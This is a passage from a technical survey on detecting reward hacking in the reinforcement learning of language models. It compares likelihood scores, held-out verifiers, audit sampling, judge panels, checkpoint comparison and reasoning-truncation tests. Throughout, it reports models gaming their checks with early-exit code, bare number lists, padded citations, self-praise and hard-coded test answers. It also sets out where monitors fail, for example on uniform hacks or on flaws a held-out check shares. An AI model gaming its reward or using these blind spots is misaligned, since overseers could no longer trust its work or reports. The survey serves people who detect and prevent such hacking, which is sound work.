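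Another measurement is how plausible a response is under the model from before reinforcement learning. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, on a task where each prompt combines a request with constraints and a program checks only the constraints. In one example, a prompt asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, a commercial-scale model, for an explanation containing exactly five numbers. The response was little more than "0 1 2 3 4", which satisfied the constraint.

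For a response y to a request x, the score is the average log-probability of its tokens under the earlier model π₀:

ℓ(y; x) = (1/|y|) Σ log π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The calculation leaves the constraints out of the prompt. Without them, a bare list of numbers is an unlikely reply, though it may be likely when the prompt includes a requirement for five numbers.

For a fixed prompt, the average of this score, −log π₀ per token, equals the policy's entropy plus its KL drift. A response can therefore be unlikely under the earlier model because the policy has become more random or because it has shifted toward different responses. A response can also be very likely under the earlier model because the policy has become more predictable without drifting far.

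Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with several rewards and had an AI judge rate from 1 to 10 how well its responses answered the request.

| Training reward | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Log-likelihood per token | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraint checks and a bonus for high likelihood | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
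| Constraint checks with a limited likelihood range | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Training on the constraint checks alone nearly doubled the share of satisfied constraints, while quality fell by almost half. The responses became shorter and much less likely under the earlier model. The same pattern appeared on average across five model configurations, with quality falling from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even where a response had already passed before training.

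Rewarding high likelihood directly produced the opposite failure. The model wrote long, repetitive text that was easy for the earlier model to predict. Only 17.7% of its two-token sequences were unique, compared with 71.3% at the start. Either a rise or a fall in likelihood can therefore indicate a failure, and a monitor that checked only for falls would have rated this run as healthier than its starting point.

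The reward in the last row of the table keeps the likelihood of responses within a range. For each prompt, the earlier model writes one response with the constraints and one without them, and the likelihoods of these two responses set the lower and upper limits. A response within the limits gets a small bonus if it satisfies at least one constraint, while one above the upper limit earns nothing. Removing the lower limit brought back the short, poor answers, with a quality of 2.16, and quality fell to 3.51 without the upper limit.

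A developer could use the same two limits for monitoring by logging the share of rollouts outside them, though Yoon and colleagues tested them only as part of the reward. The likelihood in the last row is stable partly because the model was rewarded for keeping it stable. The experiment has no run in which a model improved without either hacking the reward or being rewarded for stable likelihood, so it does not establish how often the limits would raise a false alarm.

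Publicly released models give some support from outside the experiment. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints, the one trained with reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but answered the requests less well, and its responses were less likely under the earlier one. The training also included other tasks, so the constraint checks may not explain the whole change.

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could stop the hack. At a weight of 0.05, quality stayed at its starting value of 3.98, but the share of satisfied constraints rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. The penalty stopped the hack by stopping nearly all learning, as one would expect, because it penalizes drift in any direction.

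Averaging over tokens is a weakness here too, because a five-token exit line below 200 tokens of ordinary comments changes the score only slightly. Scoring the executable code separately would make the exit line easier to find.

### Predicting a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform by reweighting the recorded behaviour of an old one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to produce a recorded sequence of actions, that sequence counts double. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few sequences carry nearly all the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this. As a fraction of n recorded sequences with weights w, it is

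(Σw)² / (n Σw²)

If a policy narrows to a behaviour that previously had probability q and otherwise keeps its old preferences, the fraction of old data that stays usable is q. That fraction is 1% when a hack that appeared in 1% of samples takes over, and 30% when the policy learns to give only honest answers on a problem where 30% of its samples were already honest answers. The measure therefore shares the main limitation of KL drift, because it depends on how rare the new behaviour was and not on whether it is correct.

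The blog post *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* tests this idea in the word-guessing game Wordle. The model had half a billion parameters and was restricted to 156 words, so the probability of every guess was known exactly. The flawed rewards gave credit for coloured letter clues, which a player can collect by prolonging the game.

Seven attempts to produce a hacker through GRPO failed. Some of them produced better Wordle players instead, because collecting clues was usually worth less than solving the puzzle. The hacking policies were therefore trained to imitate a scripted player that collected clues. The strongest of them solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0% for its starting model, so a dashboard that showed only the share of games solved would have recorded an improvement. But the policy took longer to solve them, and a score that gives more credit for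 faster solutions fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

The effective sample size was 0.00 for every confirmed hacker in the test. For a harmless variant of the original policy, the old logs gave an estimate of 0.397, within the range of 0.385 to 0.401 seen in actual play. But a low effective sample size doesn't by itself indicate hacking, because the best honest improver scored only 0.03, which is also below the threshold for a reliable estimate. When hackers were compared with a harmless policy whose weights varied equally widely, none of six diagnostics passed a pre-specified test of whether it was specific to hacking.

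Another measure, the share of a new policy's guesses to which the old policy gave only its minimum probability, separated the policies better. It was at most 5% for the harmless policies, 12% for one that simply played badly, and 15% to 16% for those that hacked the reward. It seems to reflect how often a policy does something its predecessor almost never did, which would explain why bad play raised it nearly as much as hacking.

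All of these results come from one small model and one training seed, and one apparent hacker was withdrawn after it failed to replicate. The experiments also did not include a hacker that relied on moves the old policy already made regularly. The early exit in the calendar example would be such a hack if the starting model already used it in 2% of its programs.

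## Held-out verifiers and audits of sampled responses

A held-out verifier tests whether responses are correct, whereas entropy, length and KL drift can only show that the policy has changed. The verifier can be a set of hidden tests, a stronger AI judge or an altered version of the task. People can also audit a small sample of responses by reading them. A uniform hack takes the fewest samples to find because almost every response contains it, but a check with the same flaw as the training verifier can still miss it.

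### The gap between the two scores

The simplest method is to score the same rollouts with both verifiers and plot the difference. For pass/fail rewards, let g be the share of correct rollouts and h the share of hacks, so the training score is g + h. Let c be the *catch rate*, the fraction of hacks that the held-out verifier rejects, and e the *false-alarm rate*, the fraction of correct responses that it wrongly rejects. If it also rejects everything the training verifier rejects, its score is (1 − e)g + (1 − c)h, and

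gap = ch + eg

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, two runs that both have a perfect training score can look like this:

| Policy | Catch rate | Training score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has mastered the task | Any | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Uniform hack | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform hack | 60% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Uniform hack | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the hacked run looks slightly healthier than the honest one. Hidden tests that also rely on the exit code would give this result in the calendar task. To catch the early exit, a separate program would have to call the function and compare its output with the right answer.

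The gap rarely starts at zero, so measuring it before the first update gives a baseline for later readings. In Zhang's Python experiments, it stayed near 15% of rewarded programs, which suggests a leaky verifier rather than a spreading hack. For a gap of 10% measured on 300 responses, the standard error from sampling is about 1.7 percentage points, so a rise to 15% would stand out but a rise to 11% would not.

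Running the held-out verifier on training rollouts makes sense because those are the responses that earned the reward. Also running it on a fixed set of other prompts helps, since the gap on training rollouts can change just because the batch contains harder problems.

### How many responses to audit

If an audit catches a hacked response with probability c, the chance that n independently sampled responses all fail to reveal the hack is

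(1 − hc)ⁿ

With a catch rate of 60%, five samples miss a uniform hack with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The table shows how many samples give a 95% chance of catching at least one hack.

| Hack share | Catch rate 20% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,497 | 498 | 332 |
| 5% | 299 | 99 | 66 |
| 10% | 149 | 49 | 32 |
| 25% | 59 | 19 | 12 |
| 50% | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| 100% | 14 | 4 | 2 |

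An audit therefore needs fewer samples as the hack spreads, while reward variance returns to normal. A developer can find rare hacks with fewer samples by drawing only from responses that earned the reward. If 40% of rollouts pass and 5% of all rollouts are hacks, one passing rollout in eight is a hack, and 39 samples are enough instead of 99. The samples should come from different prompts. If a hack works on only a few prompts but appears in nearly every rollout for them, reading all eight rollouts in one group reveals little more than reading one.

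The formula assumes that each hacked response gives the auditor an independent chance to notice the hack. This assumption is weakest for a uniform hack, whose responses may be nearly identical. Suppose a catch rate of 60% means that a judge always detects 60% of exploit types and never detects the rest. The chance of missing a uniform hack is then 40%, however many responses the judge reads. Adding a different kind of check helps more than enlarging the sample. If two checks each miss 40% of exploit types, and their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of types.

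False alarms also limit the usefulness of large samples. If an auditor wrongly flags 5% of correct responses, a sample of five from an honest policy will contain at least one flagged response 23% of the time, and a sample of 99 almost always will. Requiring several flags solves this for a uniform hack. With ten samples and an alarm at three flags, an honest policy triggers the alarm 1.2% of the time, and a uniform hack is caught 98.8% of the time if the misses are independent.

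A hack share of 5% is much harder to establish by counting flags. The expected share of flagged responses rises only from 5% to 7.75%, and distinguishing the two rates with 5% error in either direction takes about 840 samples. Having a person re-examine each flagged response is usually less work, since 99 samples would produce only about five false flags.

Auditing ten responses every 25 steps means reading 160 responses in a 400-step run. A fast exploit can spread mostly between two audits, as the hidden words in Prime Intellect's experiments did. The next audit would probably still find it, after at most 25 more steps of training on the hack. An automated verifier can run more often, and people can then read the responses where its verdict differs from the training verifier's.

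### Hidden tests and judges of computer programs

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared hidden tests, AI judges and human review on difficult programming problems. They gave coding agents a folder with the problem, a test script and some of the tests, so an agent could hard-code answers or edit the script. They hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

On 145 problems with clear specifications, three commercial agents produced nine solutions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four of these were honest attempts that failed a single hidden test, for example because the code missed an edge case. Rejecting them was correct, but failing a hidden test did not show that the agent had tried to cheat. Three other solutions, all by Claude Code, passed every visible and hidden test using shortcuts that did not solve the general problem. The hidden tests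 came from the same collection as the visible ones and had some of the same gaps.

AI judges did better. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. But the 308 submissions included only 12 confirmed cases of hacking or similar shortcuts. Gabor and colleagues mostly reviewed submissions that an automated check had flagged, so the count could leave out cases that every check missed.

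Judges do much worse on subtler exploits. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests them on 517 synthetic coding conversations, which average 26 messages. Of these, 268 contain a hack, and the hacks cover 54 types. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged conversations one at a time and 63% when it compared several at once. F1 combines missed hacks with false alarms, so these figures aren't catch rates. They suggest, though, that a catch rate of 60% is a more cautious assumption for subtle hacks than the near-perfect results on *EvilGenie*.

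Comparing responses is less useful for detecting a hack that every response uses. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges did better when more of the conversations in a set were honest, because the hacks then stood out. If every rollout in a group exits early, the judge has no honest rollout to compare them with. A developer could restore the contrast by adding correct responses from before training.

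Human reviewers also make mistakes. When three software engineers reviewed the same collection, their agreement on whether a conversation contained a hack had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang's audit of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test suite shows how much the rules for reviewers matter. Under the first set of rules, 69% counted as truly wrong. That share fell to 60% and then to 48% (uncertainty range 36% to 61%) as more faults in the tests were identified, along with timeouts and differences in convention. Treating every failure as a hack would have overstated the problem about twofold.

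### Altered versions of the task

Altering a task can test whether a response depends on the right things. The rule-finding problems in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* involve trains labelled eastbound or westbound. "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" is a real rule, while "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound" only lists the labels.

The held-out verifier renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other properties, then applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. The real rule still works, but the list fails because no train is named train 0 any more. The test also catches disguised lists, such as a formal rule that names one car from each eastbound train, which a hurried reader might mistake for a real rule.

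Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once. GPT-5 gave 4 shortcuts and GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models that the researchers classed as not trained with verifier-based reinforcement learning gave none, although this classification is partly a guess for commercial models. The open models OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 make a cleaner comparison because OLMo-3.1 had the same kind of training for longer. At 32 billion parameters, OLMo-3 gave no shortcuts and OLMo-3.1 gave 13.

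The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the flawed verifier and plotted its training and held-out scores, both out of 10. The scores stayed close until about step 250. The training score then kept rising while the held-out score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. A developer who compared them only for the first 200 steps would have concluded that the verifier was sound.

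Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, apply a similar idea to AI judges. They rewrite a response in two ways, changing the format but not the content, or the content but not the format. If F is the average drop in the judge's score after a format change and C the average drop after a content change, the test statistic is approximately

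G = F / (F + C)

A value of G above 0.6 suggests that the score depends mainly on format. In one example, a good summary had F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, so G was 0.35. A repetitive summary full of bullet points had F = 0.31 and C = −0.12, so G was 1.6. The paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1, but this holds only if neither F nor C is negative.

For language models, the stress test combined with two other detectors has a reported precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 74.2% and a recall (the share of hacks caught) of 78.6%. These figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. The average over all eight is about 72% for precision and 76% for recall. In runs with ten checkpoints, the alarms came a median of three checkpoints before human raters noticed a decline.

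Precision also depends on how common hacking is. About 17% of the test responses were hacks, and the false-alarm rate was 6.2%. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 11% of alarms would be correct if 1% of responses were hacks, but nearly all would be correct once almost every response contains the hack.

The figures for traditional reinforcement learning, on video games and simulated robots, are 78.4% and 81.7%. They support stress tests less than they seem to, because Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had already reported the same two figures in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* for a set of six detectors that, by their description, do not alter the task. Some of these detectors compare the reward with the true objective, which is not available in an ordinary run. Shihab and colleagues tested the detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled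 episodes, but they also used those episodes to choose the thresholds, by cross-validation. Another 13,091 episodes had no expert labels and were counted as hacked if at least three detectors agreed, so they rightly left those episodes out of the accuracy figures.

A stress test misses exploits that survive the alteration. When Akter and colleagues tried it on confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, it caught only 12% to 18% of them, because adding or removing bullet points doesn't change whether a claim is false. Tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings caught 67% to 71%. This correlation is undefined if a uniform hack gives every response the same score, but the gap between judge and human scores still shows the problem.

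The alteration therefore has to match the suspected exploit. In the calendar task, a developer could delete the body of the function and run the verifier again. A working program would fail, but a program that exits early would still get a reward of 1. This test works on a single response, so it does not need variation between rollouts.

### A panel of stronger judges

Open-ended tasks have no hidden tests, so developers often give an AI judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers satisfied. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three larger models from different companies formed a reference panel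 that never supplied the reward.

Every 25 steps, the researchers scored responses to 300 test prompts with both the training judge and the panel. They then took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected, which they call the *exploitation rate*.

| Training judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
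|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria. By the end of training, the panel judged nearly two thirds of the policy's newly gained credit to be wrong. The judge's average error rate on ordinary responses therefore poorly predicted what training would reward. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

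The exploitation rate is useful while a hack is still spreading. Once the training judge credits every criterion in every response, there are no new credits, so the rate's denominator is zero and the rate is undefined. To detect a uniform hack, a developer can also plot the difference between the two judges' total scores.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, provided a check separate from both the training judge and the panel. On it, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving and ended at 0.316. In every run, the training score was highest at the last check or the one before it, so it gave no reason to stop training.

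A stronger panel does not help if the flaw is in the rubric. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% depended on the accuracy of claims or the absence of faults. The policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, and a held-out judge with the same rubric would reward that too.

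Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal for when to stop training that takes less computation than the panel. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less likely it is to produce those responses without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric unprompted. Changes in the signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak. However, the signal could fail under a uniform hack, because if the policy gives the same hacked response with and without the rubric, the difference is zero, as it would be after complete success.

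The panel's members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but they may still share weaknesses with the training judges. Each configuration also had only one training run, so a peak could fall at a different step in another run.

### Testing a verifier before training

Before training on the access rules, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it ranks the worse of two responses higher when their true scores differ. A tie counts as half an error.

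Suppose the prepared responses for the calendar task are five working programs, four programs that fail the tests, and one early exit. Pairing each working program with each of the other responses gives 25 pairs. The verifier ranks 20 pairs correctly and ties on the five that include the early exit. Counting each tie as half an error, its selection error is 2.5/25, or 10%. Without the early exit, it would be zero, so the measure depends on which wrong responses someone thinks to include. A developer also can't calculate it from the rollouts of a uniformly hacked policy, because their true scores are all the same.

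To calculate the true scores for the access rules, a program finds every smallest set of features that determines each decision. An explanation's score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to any such set, with recall, the share of one such set that the explanation covers. If three features form the only such set and an explanation cites those three and five others, its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8. The combined F1 score is 0.55, but a verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives the explanation the maximum score.

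The researchers degraded this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a model for 150 steps with each version. The true score started at 0.731. Two values in the table are from two runs. The final training scores come from training, and the final true scores come from 96 held-out cases.

| Training verifier | Selection error | Final training score | Final true score | Steps without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
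| Exact | 0 | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Checks only the final word | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Checks only that the features are enough | 0.208 | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.132 | 1.000 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
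| Uses outdated access rules | 0.02–0.04 | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| AI judge identifies the features | 0.090 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 26 |

Four verifiers gave a final training score of 1.000, but the true scores ranged from 0.667 to 0.865. The run with outdated rules showed the opposite error, with one of the lowest training scores and one of the highest true scores. Its verifier misjudged how good the explanations were but mostly ranked them correctly, and group-based training depends mainly on the ranking.

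Selection error alone does not predict the damage, because a verifier that gives everything the same score does not teach anything. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

where damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact verifier. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score responses too highly on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic verifier can make a bad response profitable, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good ones. The formula fits the original runs well, but it underestimates the damage from the verifier that checked only the final word. With a selection error of about 0.5 and a signal in 13 of 150 steps, it predicts a loss of 0.08, and the actual loss was 0.16.

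The researchers then repeated the experiment with different software, two base models and several numerical settings. Padding appeared again, and verifiers that overrated responses were again more damaging, but the constants fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The verifier that ignored padding caused a loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the ten new ones. Adapter size, numerical precision and longer training did not explain the difference. In one case, a better starting model made the hack more harmful, raising the loss from 0.017 to 0.087. The test can therefore show that a verifier encourages a certain kind of hack, but it cannot predict how much damage the hack will do.

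Another test used 14 real access policies that the researchers converted into the same form. On the held-out policies, the padded model had the highest F1 score of any version (0.779), although its precision tied for the lowest. It cited nearly every feature, which raised recall by more than it lowered precision. Even an exact held-out score can favour a hacked model on a new task, so precision and recall need separate curves. Training on the real access policies could not test the damage formula, because the task was so easy that even the exact verifier provided no signal in 85 of 150 steps.

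Zhang tested a verifier using the starting model's mistakes. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each problem. Zhang took the programs that passed the original tests and recorded the fraction that failed the larger test set. This fraction predicted where training would reward wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across problems. On problems with at least one such failure, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the others.

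A test like this finds only mistakes that the starting model already makes fairly often. Sixteen programs for each of 250 problems give 4,000 samples. A universal exploit that the starting model produces 0.16% of the time would appear about six times, but one it produces once in a million samples would probably not appear at all. *Fuzzing*, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to find ones it handles wrongly, can catch some of these rarer cases. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies it to verifiers before training, looking for defects such as accepting a program's printed output as proof that it works. For the calendar verifier, even a short list of programs that exit, crash or print "passed" would expose the flaw.

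### When a held-out verifier stops being held out

A held-out verifier gradually loses its independence if a developer uses it to choose between checkpoints. Suppose 16 checkpoints each have a true pass rate of 50%, and the developer tests each on 300 responses. The standard error of each score is 2.9 percentage points, so the highest of the 16 scores will on average be about five points too high. Testing the chosen checkpoint on new responses removes this bias but not the verifier's systematic errors, which may be why that checkpoint scored highest.

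Adding the verifier to the reward makes its errors much more likely to be exploited, because every update then favours responses that it wrongly accepts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, training on the renamed puzzles kept the gap near zero. The policy was therefore no longer listing labels, but it may have had another shortcut, since one that survived the renaming would have scored well on both checks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that a judge's accuracy before training did not predict its accuracy once it influenced the reward, and that judges not used in training also became less accurate.

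A different model may therefore not be an independent check, because judges from several companies may all accept the same persuasive explanation. Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence, such as a program's output and a person's reading of its code.

A developer who adds a held-out verifier to the reward needs another check to replace it. Similarly, audit labels used to correct the policy, as in projected audit correction, can improve training, but measuring the remaining hack share then requires a fresh sample whose labels are never used in training.

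## Comparing checkpoints: training logs, reasoning effort and internal activations

Hidden tests and audits require a person or program that can recognize a correct answer. Another way to look for a hack is to compare the policy with an earlier version of itself or with examples collected before training. The comparison has to include data from outside the current batch, because once every rollout exits early, a detector that searches for outliers or sorts rollouts into two groups has no normal rollouts to compare them with.

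Some AI judges depend heavily on being able to compare conversations. In the tests by Deshpande and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it read coding conversations one at a time, but missed most of the hacks. When it read ten together, its detection score rose by 34 points.

### Hacks with a known starting point

Testing whether a detector can date a hack requires runs in which the date is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such runs with a system called CHERRL, in which the researchers plant the flaw themselves. One AI judge scores each response against a rubric, and another checks only for a planted feature. The reward is

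training score = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response contains the feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score stands in for the true reward, although it is still an AI judge's opinion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. They planted one of four features in each run: particular words, a warm tone, praise of the response itself, or a fixed three-part format. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the training score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The model did not adopt the warm tone on the instruction task or the format on the medical one.

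They date the onset to the first step at which two smoothed measurements have both passed their thresholds. One is the average gap between the training and clean scores, with thresholds from 0.08 to 0.12. The other is the feature's share of the highest-scoring responses, with thresholds from 15% to 30%. They repeat this for 12 combinations of thresholds, take the most common result as the onset, and use the earliest and latest results as its range. Since the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means one response in five earns it. This onset therefore falls earlier in the hack's spread than the halfway step that Deng and colleagues recorded.

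| Task and planted feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Medical, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The last column relates to what the researchers call *discoverability*, or how soon the policy finds the flaw. The column gives the odds that a successful response contains the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, during the first 60 steps. If 20% of successful responses and 32% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is 0.25/0.47, or 0.53. When the ratio is below 1, training for good answers works against the feature. Within each task, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset, but there are only six runs.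 The earliest onset also came only eight steps after the 60-step window closed, so that run's ratio may already reflect the start of the spread.

A hack's *exploitability*, meaning how fast it grows after its onset, depended more on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the words, tone and self-praise in at least 95% of 300 attempts each, but the format in only 66%. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, and changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made little difference. In the other five runs, the feature surged within 100 steps.

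A benchmark can also mislead someone comparing checkpoints by scoring a hacked model above a clean one. The medical model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, while the model trained without a planted flaw scored 47.4. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an AI judge, the self-praising model from the instruction task scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the model trained without the flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewards some of the hacks.

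### An agent that reads the log

The same researchers built a detection agent, RHDA, which receives only the step, prompt, response, rubric and training score from the training log. It does not receive the clean scores or any hint about the planted feature. The agent samples responses from the beginning, middle and end of the run and forms a hypothesis about what has changed. It then writes small programs to count the suspected feature at different steps, narrows the search to the period when the count rises, and reads more responses from that period.

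For comparison, a simpler monitor examined three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. It judged each step without comparing it with the others.

| Run | Range of onset | RHDA's estimate | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, tone | 68–79 | 75 | No alarm |
| Medical, words | 91–95 | 86 | No alarm |
| Instructions, words | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
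| Medical, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | No alarm |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |

RHDA's estimates missed the six onsets by a total of 120 steps, an average of 20 per run. The slow format hack accounts for 82 of those steps, though its estimate still falls within the range. The distance outside the ranges totals only 11 steps. With the same language model, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had corresponding totals of 198 and 80, so the search procedure contributed to the result.

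The step-by-step monitor missed three of the six runs. When given the training scores, it still missed three, and its total error on the others rose from 217 to 300 steps. The comparison was uneven because RHDA used about 17 times as many tokens, but an RHDA search cost only about five cents, which is negligible next to the cost of a training run.

RHDA identified when the change happened more accurately than what the change was. It labelled the tone hack "meta-commentary padding" and one of the word hacks "length inflation", although its evidence for "length inflation" included the planted phrase "feel free". Every run in the test contained a hack, so the test did not measure how often RHDA raises false alarms on honest runs, where the model's writing also changes.

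This method still works when the hack is uniform by the end of a run, as long as the log goes back to before the hack began. Comparing only the start and end of the log can show that something changed, but not when. An early trial with another language model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the instruction run with planted words, and it put the onset at step 631, more than 500 steps too late.

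A log records only what the policy did in the training environment, but saved checkpoints allow new experiments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. The researchers fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other version reversed these preferences. Both versions made the early checkpoint break far fewer promises. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. This suggests that the model came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewards, which ordinary rollouts might not reveal.

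### How early the reasoning secures the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check it for signs of an exploit. But simple exploits need no reasoning, so they may not appear in the text. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three rewards that it could exploit without thinking through how. Even checkpoints that frequently hacked did not describe the hack consistently.

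Biddulph and Carroll then used the same rewards to optimize the model's instructions instead of its parameters. Another language model read the responses and their rewards, rewrote the instructions, and kept versions that earned more. Instructions that led to frequent hacking usually spelled out the exploit. This search uses the reward and the prompts but not the trained policy, so it doesn't depend on the share of hacks in a training run, but it could find a different exploit from the one the policy uses. In most experiments, the researchers also told the rewriting model to look for exploits.

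In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) instead measure the effort behind an answer. They assume that exploiting a flaw takes less effort than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE (unrelated to the benchmark of the same name by Deshpande and colleagues), cuts the policy's reasoning short at several points, forces an immediate answer each time, and records the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of reasoning kept.

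In an invented example with cuts at every 20%, an honest response might earn average rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, for a score of 0.35. A response that relies on a leaked answer might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1.0 at every later cut, for a score of 0.98. The two full responses could be equally long and plausible.

The method uses the model's average TRACE score before reinforcement learning as a baseline and counts any response that scores higher as a hack. Because it compares each response with the starting model, it can flag every response in a uniformly hacked batch. It also needs no held-out verifier. But if the starting model already exploits the flaw, the baseline is too high and the method misses hacks.

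The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters and a Llama model on math and programming tasks with planted flaws. In math, one flaw put the correct answer before the question, disguised as a problem number, and another made the verifier accept any negative answer. Most runs used RLOO. The policy's TRACE score rose sharply as it began to hack, while the score of a model trained without the flaw stayed flat. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GRPO, the hacking model's score rose again and the other model's score fell. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed in similar ways whether or not the model was hacking.

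In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for an AI monitor that read the reasoning. On programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 when only a quarter or half of the mathematics problems contained a flaw.

These results may not carry over to a policy that has mastered its task, because it may also reach the answer early. Wang, Joshi and colleagues raise a related problem, in which a model keeps writing after reaching the right answer. They suggest measuring how much the score has risen on problems known to have no flaw and adjusting the baseline accordingly, but they did not test this. A developer would need that adjustment to tell a uniform hack from success.

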